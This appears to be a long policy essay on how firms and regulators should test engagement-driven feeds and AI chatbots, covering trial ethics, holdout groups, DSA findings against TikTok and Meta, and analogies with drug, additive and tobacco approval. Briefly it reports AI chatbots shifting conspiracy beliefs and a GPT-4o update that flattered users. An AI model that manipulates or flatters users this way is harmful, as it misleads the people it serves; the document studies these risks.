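Suppose one user in 10,000 has a mental health crisis in any month, and a new feature doubles that rate. To detect the increase within a month, a firm would need a trial with about 235,000 people using the feature and as many without it, and the feature would cause about 24 additional crises. An ethics committee should not approve a trial designed to detect this harm. But if the firm released the feature to 50 million users with no holdout group, it would cause about 5,000 additional crises a month, and the firm might never learn of them.

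Laboratory researchers avoid the problem by keeping the stakes low. Akbulut and colleagues invented the investment funds, supplements and charities in their experiments. An ethics committee at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, oversaw the work. Participants learned the truth afterwards from a video and written instructions, then took a compulsory quiz. But an experiment with invented supplements is weak evidence of how a system would influence someone deciding whether to stop taking a real medicine. King writes that the company is exploring how to test more serious subjects ethically, such as deeply held personal beliefs.

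Researchers can sometimes undo the harm a study does to its participants. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief, but later corrections reversed the increase. Emotional attachment may be harder to reverse, because someone who has grown fond of an AI companion over two months may still miss it after reading an explanation of the study.

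Product tests often receive much less ethical scrutiny than academic experiments. In January 2012, Facebook reduced the number of emotional posts in the feeds of about 689,000 users to see whether their own posts would change. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations. The company relied on its general terms of use instead of asking those users for consent, and many people objected when they found out. Requiring individual consent for every A/B test would be impractical and would leave out users who ignore the request. A reasonable compromise would require independent review whenever a firm has identified a serious possible harm, and let users opt out of such experiments.

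Firms can design tests that reduce users' exposure to harm. To study the effects of flattery, a firm can make a chatbot less flattering for some users, rather than more, and compare them with everyone else. For a new feature, it can decide in advance what level of harm would stop the trial, start with adult volunteers, and exclude people in crisis. Excluding people in crisis protects them during the trial, but the firm then doesn't learn how the feature affects those most likely to be harmed. Later stages of the release should therefore include close monitoring and quick access to human help.

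### A minimum test file

A duty to assess is easier to enforce if the law specifies what a firm must record. The following file is illustrative, and a careful firm would already have most of it:

1. *The change.* What the firm altered, every reward signal in training, and the figures that managers will use to decide on release. The firm tests the combined version that users will receive.
2. *Possible harms.* The harms that the objective could encourage, the people most at risk, and the result that would stop the launch, all written down before testing.
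3. *Simulated use.* Results from long conversations or sessions, with and without memory, including users in distress and users who ignore the rules.
4. *Human results.* The baseline, the number of participants, how many dropped out, the margin of error and the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect. At least one measure must differ from the system's objective.
5. *Disagreement.* Any objections from testers, the name of the person who overruled them and the reasons.
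6. *Release plan.* The size of each stage, the length of the holdout, the stopping limits and the time needed to restore the old version.
7. *Gaps.* Effects that the tests could not measure, such as interference between users and harm that takes months, and how the firm will look for them later.

OpenAI could have assembled much of this file for the GPT-4o update in a day or two. The fourth item would have shown that its main user measures closely resembled the training reward, and the fifth would have required someone to explain in writing why favourable ratings outweighed the testers' doubts. OpenAI might still have released the update, but a regulator could then have asked to see the explanation.

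The file should be shorter for small changes, and a firm that corrects a spelling mistake in a menu should not need a file at all. A start-up could use standard simulations and published trials of similar products for most of the third and fourth items. The start-up would still have to test its own product on people if it used a new kind of reward or served a group that earlier trials had left out.

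The Knight essay recommends that those who deploy AI assess the risks of particular uses rather than systemic risks, and that they bring in outside experts. The first recommendation seems too narrow for feeds, since part of the harm can come from users' effects on one another. But the second would improve the assessment at little cost. A sleep researcher could choose better measures of late-night use than an engineer whose job is to increase viewing time, and a child psychologist would probably notice a manipulative goodbye message sooner than an automated test would.

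## Monitoring, audits and enforcement after release

A firm that has tested a feed carefully before release still has to keep checking it, because the feed and its users both change. Engineers retrain the feed on new behaviour, and users get used to its safeguards. In the first week, people may go to bed when they see a reminder to take a break, but by the third month they may dismiss it without reading it.

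Engineers can also retune the objective without changing the interface. Suppose a feed scores each clip as the number of seconds a user will probably watch, plus 500 times the chance that the user will share it. A clip with 40 expected seconds and a 2% chance of a share scores 50. Another, with 25 seconds and a 6% chance, scores 55, so the feed shows it first. If engineers halve the weight on sharing, the scores become 45 and 40, and the order reverses. After this change to a single number, an assessment of the old feed would be a poor guide to what millions of people see.

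### The duties as a cycle

Before launching the short-video app, the firm chooses an outcome to *monitor*, such as the share of under-18s who use the app after midnight, and decides that this share must stay within 2 percentage points of a holdout group's. It also has to *report incidents*, for example when a hospital links a child's self-harm to the feed.

Incident reports are weak evidence of harm when a product is this popular. If 50 million people use the app and 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, about 5,000 users a year will die that way even if the app has no effect. The details in the reports are more useful, because if several families describe the same sequence of clips, the firm knows what to measure next. The AI Act already makes developers of the most advanced general-purpose models report serious incidents, but the DSA has no equivalent duty for a feed's effects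 on well-being.

In March the engineers want to reward the feed when people watch a clip twice. This changes the objective, so the firm must reassess the feed before releasing the update. A new kind of personal data or a new group of users should also trigger a reassessment. So should the total change since the last assessment, because a firm could otherwise avoid reassessment by splitting a large change into many small ones. The firm expects little effect and releases the update. By May, 14% of under-18s with the update are using the app after midnight, compared with 11% of the holdout group.

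That gap is over the limit, so the firm has to *mitigate*. It silences notifications for minors after 10 p.m., starting with a random half of them so that it can *verify* the effect. In that half, the share falls to 13.5%, which is still too high. The firm therefore *withdraws* the update, restores the earlier version and goes back to monitoring. Withdrawal is harder for an AI companion, because users may have grown attached to the version the firm wants to remove.

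### What a permanent holdout group adds

An ordinary A/B test compares a new version with the last one and then ends. A permanent holdout group stays on an old version for a year or more, so comparing it with other users shows the combined effect of all the updates in that time. The comparison also separates the effects of the updates from outside causes. Suppose average night-time use rises from 40 minutes in June to 50 in August among teenagers who receive the updates, and from 40 to 47 among those in the holdout group. The summer holidays and other outside causes account for about seven of the extra minutes, and the updates for three. Without the holdout group, neither the firm nor its critics could tell how much of the ten-minute rise the updates caused.

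Firms should keep some users off features that increase use, but be much more reluctant to withhold protections. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to show users fewer clusters of potentially harmful videos, but kept 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. It wanted to know whether the safer feed was less "sticky". The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* describes the test, drawing on Bloomberg's account of a sealed company document.

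The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes, such as sadness, that its rules allowed, while almost 10% broke its rules. One case cannot show whether the safer feed would have saved him. TikTok calls the test routine and says it has since refined its methods. In a lawsuit brought by New York, it confirmed that some users may keep the "original experience" during tests but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*).

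An internal TikTok document recommended a control group of less than 1% and a test of seven days. Even 1% would be more than enough. A holdout group of about 20,000 people, compared with everyone else, is large enough to detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, and TikTok used 750 times as many. A week is probably enough too, because a change in what the feed recommends shows up within days. A former leader in TikTok's trust and safety team told Bloomberg that the test should also have excluded minors and suicide videos. Alternatively, a firm could give everyone some protection and compare two strengths of it.

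The New York lawsuit also alleges that TikTok gave thousands of people, including children, versions of safety tools that did nothing. One of the tools was "Algo Refresh", which resets a user's recommendations (Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). Participants in medical trials agree that they may get a placebo, but if the allegation is true, these users thought they had received the help they asked for.

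A regulator that permits holdouts should therefore ask about them. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), two US senators sent TikTok a good set of questions. They asked how many minors were in each group, which measures TikTok used, whether it assessed the risk of withholding the protection, and whether the protection reduced exposure. They also asked whether TikTok had ever dropped a safety feature because it might reduce engagement.

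### The DSA's checks

Article 35 of the DSA requires mitigation that is "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and that suits the specific risks the firm has found. The firm can change its design, recommender, default settings or policies, or enforce its existing rules better. A break reminder is inexpensive and proportionate, but it isn't effective if everybody dismisses it. Shutting down the feed would work but would hardly be proportionate.

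Effective mitigation can be expensive. Isola, in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, points out that features such as infinite scroll hold people's attention, which earns platforms their advertising revenue. A firm might therefore argue that an order to change such features violates its freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. X made this argument when the Commission objected to its blue check marks, which users could mistake for proof of identity. The Commission rejected the argument and in December 2025 fined X €120 million for the check marks and other breaches. Changing a badge threatens a company's income much less than changing its feed, so the argument may be stronger for TikTok or Meta.

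Under the DSA, each firm chooses and pays the independent auditor who checks its compliance every year, but it cannot make the fee depend on the result or keep the same auditor for more than ten consecutive years. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the firm has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. Since the DSA does not define how large a reduction in risk counts as effective, an auditor can more easily confirm that a firm followed its own method than judge whether the method was good.

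Outside access to a firm's data matters most for measurements that the firm would prefer not to make. Researchers can apply through a national regulator for internal data to study systemic risks and their mitigation. The firm may ask the regulator to amend the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Researchers can also ask for data that is already public, but in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that neither TikTok nor Meta gave them adequate access (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

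Very large services must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. This lets users opt out, but it cannot replace a holdout group, because people who opt out may differ from those who do not. Opting out also may not undo earlier effects. When Gauthier and colleagues switched people on X back to a chronological feed, their political views did not measurably change.

The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, which would be about $12 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue. The Commission can also impose periodic penalties until a firm complies.

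### The findings against TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings about designs that influence how long people use a service or what it shows them. Preliminary findings are accusations that the firm can still answer, and none of the three cases had reached a final decision by early December 2026.

#### TikTok's addictive design, 6 February

The European Commission argued that TikTok constantly "rewards" users with new videos, which makes them want to keep scrolling and puts their brains into "autopilot mode". At this stage, it thinks TikTok should phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. The Commission based these views on TikTok's risk reports and internal data, published research, and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. Stokel-Walker reported that TikTok called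 the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

The Commission's complaint about TikTok's risk assessment looks stronger than its claim that infinite scroll puts users on autopilot. TikTok can measure how long minors use the app at night, and if it left this out of its assessment, that is a plain omission. To show that infinite scroll makes people lose control, the Commission would need evidence that separates the effect of the scrolling from the appeal of the videos.

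#### Facebook and Instagram, 10 July

The findings against Meta concern similar features. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the European Commission accuses Meta of disregarding information about minors' night-time use and how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. Users can easily dismiss the time limits, including those that Meta turns on by default for teenagers, and the Commission doubts that tips in a separate "safety centre" do enough. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender less "engagement-oriented".

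Meta did not list physical and mental well-being as a separate risk in its 2025 risk reports. It explained that well-being was relevant to all the problems it assessed, and it gave higher severity scores to problems that could damage people's health. This is a reasonable way to organise a report, but Isola found no later analysis of how engagement-driven features affect well-being, and no specific measures against excessive use. In an earlier round, the civil society groups Liberties and EPD found Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram nearly identical, although the two services have different users and content.

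Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for the decision against Meta contestable and sees the decision mainly as a strategic and symbolic step. Article 35 does not forbid infinite scroll or autoplay. The Commission will have to show that Meta's existing measures fail to meet the legal standard, not just that it prefers a different design. The Commission reached these findings almost 26 months after opening the investigation, whereas the TikTok Lite case was over in 105 days.

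#### TikTok's rabbit holes, 6 November

In July the Commission also issued findings about the safety of minors' accounts on TikTok, and in November it turned to how the recommender selects videos. Officials told Martin that, to their knowledge, no regulator had taken this kind of enforcement action before. With advice from mental health specialists and system designers, they examined roughly 20,000 videos. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, to study the harm that comes from repetition.

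TikTok's "dispersion" system is supposed to stop the feed from recommending one similar video after another, and users can refresh their feed or tap "not interested". The Commission considers all of these safeguards ineffective. Officials said a refresh helps only briefly and "not interested" stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission as explaining that the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something. Someone who taps "not interested" but still pauses on dieting videos would therefore keep getting them.

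The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok responded that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distort how its platform works, and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control". Controls matter more on TikTok than on a service where people begin by choosing friends to follow, because TikTok starts by inferring a new user's interests from signals such as viewing time (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

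### How TikTok rated its own risk

TikTok had examined this problem in its 2025 risk assessment, under the name "Concentrated Content". It acknowledged that its recommendations may narrow what people see and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being, even if every video follows the rules. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) traces how TikTok turned this concern into a rating.

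TikTok grouped Concentrated Content with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges under "Online Engagement Risks". It rated the severity of the whole category as "Medium-High" and the probability of harm as "Likely", for an overall risk of "Medium-High" before mitigation. After counting its safeguards, TikTok lowered the overall rating to "Medium".

A single rating for the category does not show which risks fell, for whom, or by how much. If TikTok had halved the number of dangerous challenges that children see but done nothing about rabbit holes, the category could still have moved from "Medium-High" to "Medium". The rating also covers both adults and minors, so a reader cannot tell whether the risk fell for minors. The labels have no numbers attached, so the change could be a fall of 5% or 50%.

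#### Removed videos

TikTok supported the lower rating with counts of videos it had removed. Between July 2024 and March 2025, it removed 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its dangerous activities policy, all after users reported them. These figures appear in *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), which compares the EU reports of TikTok and Meta with documents from American lawsuits.

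A count of removals is hard to interpret even for videos that break the rules, because it can rise when TikTok finds more of them or when people upload more. Isola argues that the count is largely irrelevant to rabbit holes, because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok allows. A girl who sees 60 permitted dieting videos a day would still see 60 if TikTok removed every forbidden video.

#### Users of control tools

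TikTok reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out particular hashtags or keywords by March 2025. That is about 1.6% of its EU community, which TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) puts at 169 million. If those people had previously seen as much potentially harmful material as everyone else, even perfect filters would have reduced the total by only about 1.6%. The reduction could be larger if the people most at risk were more likely to use the filters, but the number of users does not show whether they were, or whether the same kind of video came back under a different hashtag.

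#### A measurement that would answer the question

TikTok would first have to define repeated exposure, which its description of dispersion does not do. Isola notes that the company does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates and says only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". A workable definition might be at least 20 videos on one sensitive theme, such as dieting or sadness, among 100 consecutive videos. TikTok could then randomly assign users to stronger or weaker dispersion and compare the groups.

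If 8% of users with weaker dispersion reach that level in a month, compared with 6% of users with stronger dispersion, the stronger version has cut repeated exposure by a quarter. But 6% of 169 million is still about 10 million people, and a regulator might reasonably doubt that the remaining risk is acceptable. TikTok would need to report results separately for minors and for people who had already lingered on such videos, since an overall average could hide a rise among them. It should also measure how long each episode lasts and how many similar videos people see in the week after they tap "not interested".

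Whatever its ethics, the 2021 test in the United States had the random groups needed for this comparison. TikTok could have used them to measure how much dispersion reduced repeated exposure, as well as how it affected engagement.

Outsiders can make a rougher measurement with test accounts. Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People's Mental Health* (2025) revisits 2023 research that used accounts simulating 13-year-olds to find out what the feed recommended to a child interested in mental health. Dittmer's *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (2026) reports that in some of Amnesty's tests, a few sad videos led within an hour to a stream of depressive ones, some of which mentioned suicidal thoughts. These tests show that the feed can create a rabbit hole, but only TikTok can count how many real children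 behave like the test accounts and end up in one.

### Whether firms should mark their own work

The law firm Slaughter and May describes Articles 34 and 35 as a system of "self-incrimination". A platform must explain why it is dangerous and what it has done about it, and the Commission then decides whether it has done enough. This gives platforms good reason to write long reports with few numbers.

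Court documents suggest that both TikTok and Meta could have reported many more numbers. According to Chapman and Steinberg, TikTok's internal studies found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m. TikTok's managers at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. A firm that expects this and still presents the reminder as mitigation knows the reminder will have almost no effect.

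Plaintiffs chose most of these documents, some are several years old, and some concern only American users. The companies say they have not yet had a full opportunity to present their own evidence. Even so, the documents are strong evidence that the firms can measure these things, the main point in dispute. The problem also goes beyond rabbit holes. TikTok also rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights "Medium", and ECNL (2026), a legal non-profit, found too little information in the report to verify that rating.

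The best argument for self-assessment is that firms hold the data, and a regulator collecting it all itself would need constant access to very private information. Self-assessment also gives the regulator reports to test. Firms published their first ones only in November 2024, and the Commission has since checked TikTok's and Meta's against internal documents and its own research. One official told Martin that investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm" to test TikTok's feed.

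This pressure seems to affect what firms write in their risk reports. TikTok listed ten systemic risks in 2023, none of which explicitly covered excessive use. It added a category for online well-being in 2024, a few months after the Commission opened its investigation. Isola thinks the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, but finds that TikTok's measures against excessive use hardly changed the following year.

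Dittmer, of Amnesty International, objects that this approach is slow and leaves regulators to prove, without clear standards, that a firm has failed. Dittmer wants binding design standards, with firms responsible for showing that they meet them. Slaughter and May makes a similar complaint from the firms' side, since firms must assess risks that neither the law nor official guidance clearly describes. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) suggests that the board of national regulators examine firms' assessments critically and draw on research by academics and civil society groups.

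The critics are right about the reports, but the information would get worse if firms stopped doing the measurement. A better solution would be for the Commission to choose what firms measure. It could require every firm that runs a large video feed to report the same few figures, including night-time use by minors and repeated exposure to sensitive themes, each compared with a holdout group. Auditors would check the underlying data, and a firm without the figures could not lower its own risk rating.

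Firms would learn to meet the published measures. If the limit were 20 similar videos in 100, a feed might show 19. The Commission already keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them. It should also keep some tests secret alongside the public figures, so that firms know what the law expects but not every way the Commission will check.

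## How medicines, food additives and tobacco are approved

Companies that make medicines, food additives or cigarettes generally have to convince an authority that a new product meets a legal standard before they sell it, whereas TikTok could decide for itself that the remaining risk from its feed was "Medium". Kommerskollegium compares AI systems with medicines and food additives but not with tobacco, although American tobacco law is the closest match because its standard depends on how a product changes people's behaviour.

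### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new drug must prove that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use. It usually runs trials in three phases. In phase 1 it gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2 it tries the drug on up to a few hundred patients, and in phase 3 it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more. If the company fails to show a benefit, the regulator refuses the drug, even if nobody has shown that it does harm.

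A drug can meet the standard even if it causes harm. Regulators accept chemotherapy that makes people very ill because the cancer would kill them, but they would not accept it for headaches.

Trials of this size miss rare harms. If none of n participants suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). So a harm that never appears in a trial of 3,000 people could affect one person in 1,000, or 10,000 people if ten million take the drug. For this reason, companies must keep reporting side effects after approval, and regulators can order further studies, restrict a drug's use or withdraw it.

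Testing before approval can also miss common harms, as it did with the painkiller Vioxx. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx in May 1999, using data on about 5,000 people who had taken it, which showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. Merck, the manufacturer, later ran a three-year trial to see whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Among about 2,600 participants, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo, and the gap appeared only after about 18 months. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after millions of people had used it. Individual doctors could hardly have noticed the problem, since many older patients have heart attacks anyway.

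### Food additives

The EU permits a food additive only if it is safe at the proposed level of use, meets a technological need that manufacturers could not reasonably meet in another way, and does not mislead consumers. The additive must also benefit consumers, for example by keeping food fresh. The applicant supplies the evidence, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) evaluates it, and the Commission and member states decide.

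Safety usually depends on an *acceptable daily intake*, the amount a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk. Toxicologists give animals different doses and find the highest one that produces no harmful effect. They divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others:

acceptable daily intake = no-effect dose / (10 × 10)

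The no-effect dose of the sweetener aspartame in rats was 4,000 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, so the acceptable intake is one-hundredth of that, 40 mg per kilogram. A 60 kg adult could have 2,400 mg a day, the amount in eight cans of a diet drink with 300 mg in each. A 20 kg child would reach the limit before finishing a third can.

EFSA compares this limit with how much of the additive people consume from all foods combined, including people who consume unusually large amounts. AI assessments have no equivalent. TikTok and Meta each report on their own services, and neither has to assess the combined effect on a teenager who spends an hour on TikTok and then another on Instagram.

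Regulators can withdraw an additive's approval. The EU ordered a re-evaluation of every additive it had authorised before 2009, including titanium dioxide, a white colouring in sweets and chewing gum. In 2021 EFSA concluded that it could no longer consider titanium dioxide safe, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned the colouring the following year without requiring proof that it had made anyone ill.

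A 1958 law created a large exception to the US approval rule for food additives by exempting substances that qualified experts "generally recognise as safe". The exemption was meant for ingredients such as vinegar and salt, but the FDA has long let companies decide that their own ingredients qualify, using experts they choose, without telling the agency. In 2022 almost 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil product that contained tara flour, a protein ingredient. The FDA did not announce until 2024 that tara flour failed to qualify for the exemption. In March 2025 the US health secretary told the agency to explore stopping companies from exempting their own ingredients in this way.

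The DSA's pre-launch duty has a similar weakness, since it relies on the firm's own judgement. An exemption for low-risk AI features would be safer if firms had to register each use of the exemption and give a page of reasons that a regulator could check.

### How US tobacco law counts users and non-users

Congress created the American tobacco standard in 2009. Under the U.S. Code's *Application for review of certain tobacco products* (2011), the FDA must refuse a new product unless the applicant shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA must consider the whole population, including people who do not use the product. This includes whether existing tobacco users would become more or less likely to stop, and whether other people would become more or less likely to start.

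Applicants must disclose everything they know, or reasonably should know, about investigations into the product's health risks. After authorisation, they must keep records and submit reports if the FDA requires them. The agency must withdraw authorisation if the product no longer meets the standard, so a vape that helped smokers at first could lose its authorisation if teenagers later took it up.

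A calculation shows how the standard works. Suppose a smoker loses 100 units of health and a vaper loses 5. A new fruit-flavoured vape leads 20,000 smokers to switch completely and 100,000 people who have never smoked to start vaping. The smokers gain 20,000 × 95 = 1.9 million units and the new vapers lose 500,000, so the population gains 1.4 million. But if more than about 15% of the new vapers go on to smoke, the population has a net loss.

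The result also depends on what else is for sale. Suppose 18,000 of the same smokers would switch to a tobacco-flavoured vape, and only 10,000 new users would take it up. Compared with that product, the fruit flavour adds 2,000 switchers (a gain of 190,000 units) and 90,000 new vapers (a loss of 450,000), so it harms public health even if none of the new vapers ever smokes.

Lindblom (2020), in *What Is "Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health"*, concludes that the tobacco standard concerns only the health of the population as a whole, not costs or other effects. Most of what a feed does is entertain people, and a regulator applying the same standard would not count that as a benefit.

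### Flavoured vapes and the Supreme Court

In 2016 the FDA extended these rules to vapes, which were already on sale. By the deadline in September 2020, more than 500 companies had applied to sell over 6.5 million products. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Summer 2026 Fourth Edition Update Memo* (2026) reprints the Supreme Court opinion that describes how the FDA handled these applications. In 2019 the FDA had told companies that they would not need long-term studies. In July 2021 an internal memo described applications with neither a randomised trial nor a study that followed users over time as having a "fatal flaw". The agency then issued a first wave of denials covering about 1.2 million products.

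The FDA wanted evidence that sweet-flavoured vapes helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did, by enough to outweigh the greater risk to young people. It had also said that companies' marketing plans, including measures to keep children from buying vapes, were critical to its review. But it then decided not to read the plans of the companies in the case "for the sake of efficiency".

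Two of those companies sued, and in April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of their case. Howe explains in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* that an agency may change its position if it acknowledges the change, gives reasons and considers people who relied on the old one. The justices found the denials consistent enough with the FDA's earlier guidance on evidence and comparisons, although Justice Alito described the agency as "feeling its way toward a final stance". They sent the question of the unread marketing plans back to the lower court.

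*The Battle over Flavor* (Petrikovsky and Hull, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld the FDA's comparison with tobacco flavour as "a balancing test, not a ban". Eight weeks later, different judges on that court decided that the FDA should have consulted the public before adopting the comparison, and overturned several more denials. Their ruling, *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026), notes that the agency had authorised just 45 vapes from more than six million applications.

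Drug companies have had far less success in court than vape makers. According to The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025), the leading casebook reports no case in which an applicant persuaded a court to reverse the FDA's refusal of a new drug. Companies usually do more studies and apply again. A large AI firm would probably go to court, as vape makers have, especially if the law didn't make clear what evidence was required.

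The FDA has since accepted another way to meet the tobacco standard. In May 2026 it authorised vapes made by Glas, including the first it has allowed in flavours other than tobacco or menthol. Users have to verify their age with an official ID and keep the vape near a paired phone, which also runs random biometric checks. The FDA (2026) concluded that these controls should keep young people from using the product, and required Glas to measure whether they do.

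Perrone (2026), in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, reports that the mango and blueberry e-cigarettes were not significantly better than tobacco-flavoured ones at helping smokers switch. The FDA decided that they did not have to be, because the controls had reduced the risk to young people. Its reasoning is coherent, but the published memo is only six pages long, compared with more than 90 for Juul's menthol vapes, and omits how many smokers took part in the study.

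An approval rule also needs an agency that can enforce it. In a lawsuit filed in September 2026, the tobacco company Altria (2026) accuses the FDA of having a backlog of millions of applications and missing the 180-day legal deadline for reviewing them. In May, the agency had published a policy that let companies sell more vapes and nicotine pouches without authorisation. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that the policy surprised senior officials in the FDA's own tobacco centre. Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance* reports that paediatricians, health groups and parents have sued to stop it.

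### Updates, doses and endpoints

A drug company tests a molecule and then sells the same molecule for years. Tobacco law treats a product as new after any modification, including a change to how it delivers nicotine, so that the product sold is still the one that was tested. If engineers produced a new version of a feed every week and each version needed a 180-day review, about 26 versions would be under review at any time.

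The maker of an AI medical device can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will test them and what results it will accept. The maker can then update the device within those limits without applying again. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* also treats repeated local monitoring after release as central to oversight, and calls for special ways to evaluate large language models. A similar plan for a feed might let engineers retrain it freely but require a new assessment if they added a reward signal.

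Dose is harder to transfer to AI. Minutes of use are easy to count, but half an hour of dieting clips may do more harm than two hours of cooking clips. Suppose a trial found no effect on sleep from 30 minutes of scrolling after 10 p.m. Dividing by 10 to allow for differences between people would give a limit of three minutes, too low to be taken seriously. Relying on the no-effect dose could also benefit a firm that ran a poor trial, because a small study is less likely to detect harm and can make a higher dose look safe. EFSA now prefers to fit a curve to the results from all the doses instead.

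A food additive also has no objective, whereas a feed rewarded for viewing time can learn which users might watch more and show them what keeps them watching. Nicotine is a closer comparison because it makes people want more of it.

Drug trials have an *endpoint*, the outcome that decides whether the treatment worked, such as survival or the number of heart attacks. Tobacco regulators can count people who quit and people who start. For a companion chatbot, researchers might choose loneliness, time with friends, dependence or sleep, and the chatbot could improve some of these while worsening others. If researchers choose after seeing the results, they can easily pick an outcome that supports the conclusion they want. If a chatbot has no effect at all and researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant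 result. A regulator could fix two or three endpoints for each type of product in advance, but it would first have to decide how to weigh benefits such as companionship against harms such as lost sleep.

### The baseline problem

Every claim about harm compares a product with an alternative, and the choice of alternative can reverse the result. Suppose teenagers who use a particular video feed sleep for an average of 7 hours 40 minutes. Careful experiments establish how long the same teenagers would sleep in four other situations:

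| Alternative | Average sleep | Apparent effect of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| The previous version of the feed | 7 h 41 min | 1 minute lost |
| The same clips in chronological order | 7 h 50 min | 10 minutes lost |
| A rival's more absorbing app | 7 h 30 min | 10 minutes gained |
| No short-video apps at all | 8 h | 20 minutes lost |

All four results are correct. The firm could call its feed harmless or even good for sleep, and a campaigner could blame it for 20 lost minutes a night, without either misreporting any data.

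In a trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis, 0.4% of those taking Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that naproxen protected the heart. Because the trial had no placebo group, it could not show whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack or naproxen lowered it. Vioxx stayed on sale for another four years.

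The right baseline depends on the decision. A court considering whether to remove one feed from the market should ask what that feed's users would do instead, and many would probably move to a rival. But this comparison works badly as a rule for the whole industry, which needs a baseline that no firm controls. If two firms run feeds that are equally harmful to users' sleep, each can show that its own is no worse than the other's, and both will pass.

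Comparing each version with the last one lets small losses add up. American tobacco law avoids this in its simpler route to market, which is for products that are "substantially equivalent" to an older one. The older product must have been on sale on 15 February 2007, so a company cannot keep choosing newer products for the comparison. A legislature could set a fixed reference for video feeds too, such as the same clips in chronological order without autoplay.

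Regulators could also borrow the FDA's approach to flavoured vapes, which compared the riskier flavour with a plainer version that already offered much of the benefit. A firm that wanted to use autoplay for minors would then have to show that autoplay gives them something worthwhile that the plain feed does not. More viewing would not count as a benefit, since that is the behaviour in question.

What people would do without an AI companion also varies. Suppose that 30 of every 100 users would otherwise spend the evening alone, and the companion improves their mood by 2 points on a 10-point scale. The other 70 would have called a friend, and they end up 1 point worse off. The average user loses 0.1 points, so the product would fail a test based on the average, even though it helps nearly a third of its users. A regulator might reasonably allow the companion but forbid the firm from sending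 notifications that interrupt people's evenings with friends.

### Changes that users endorse

An assessment that counted only minutes of use would treat two people alike if each spent an extra hour a day on the same app. But one might be delighted to be learning the guitar from its clips, while the other regrets every morning that the app kept them up.

Under tobacco law, leading people to start smoking counts against a product, even if they are happy to smoke. This is easier to defend for nicotine than for video, because smoking is deadly and addictive, and most smokers start as adolescents. Applying the same approach to feeds would let a regulator overrule adults on how they spend their free time.

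Asking users whether they approve is not enough either, since the system may have shaped their answer. In the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, recommenders moved people towards preferences that were easier to serve, and those people might well have approved of the result. Asking users before they start could rule out changes they would later welcome. Someone who came to love opera through a recommender, for example, might have refused it at the outset.

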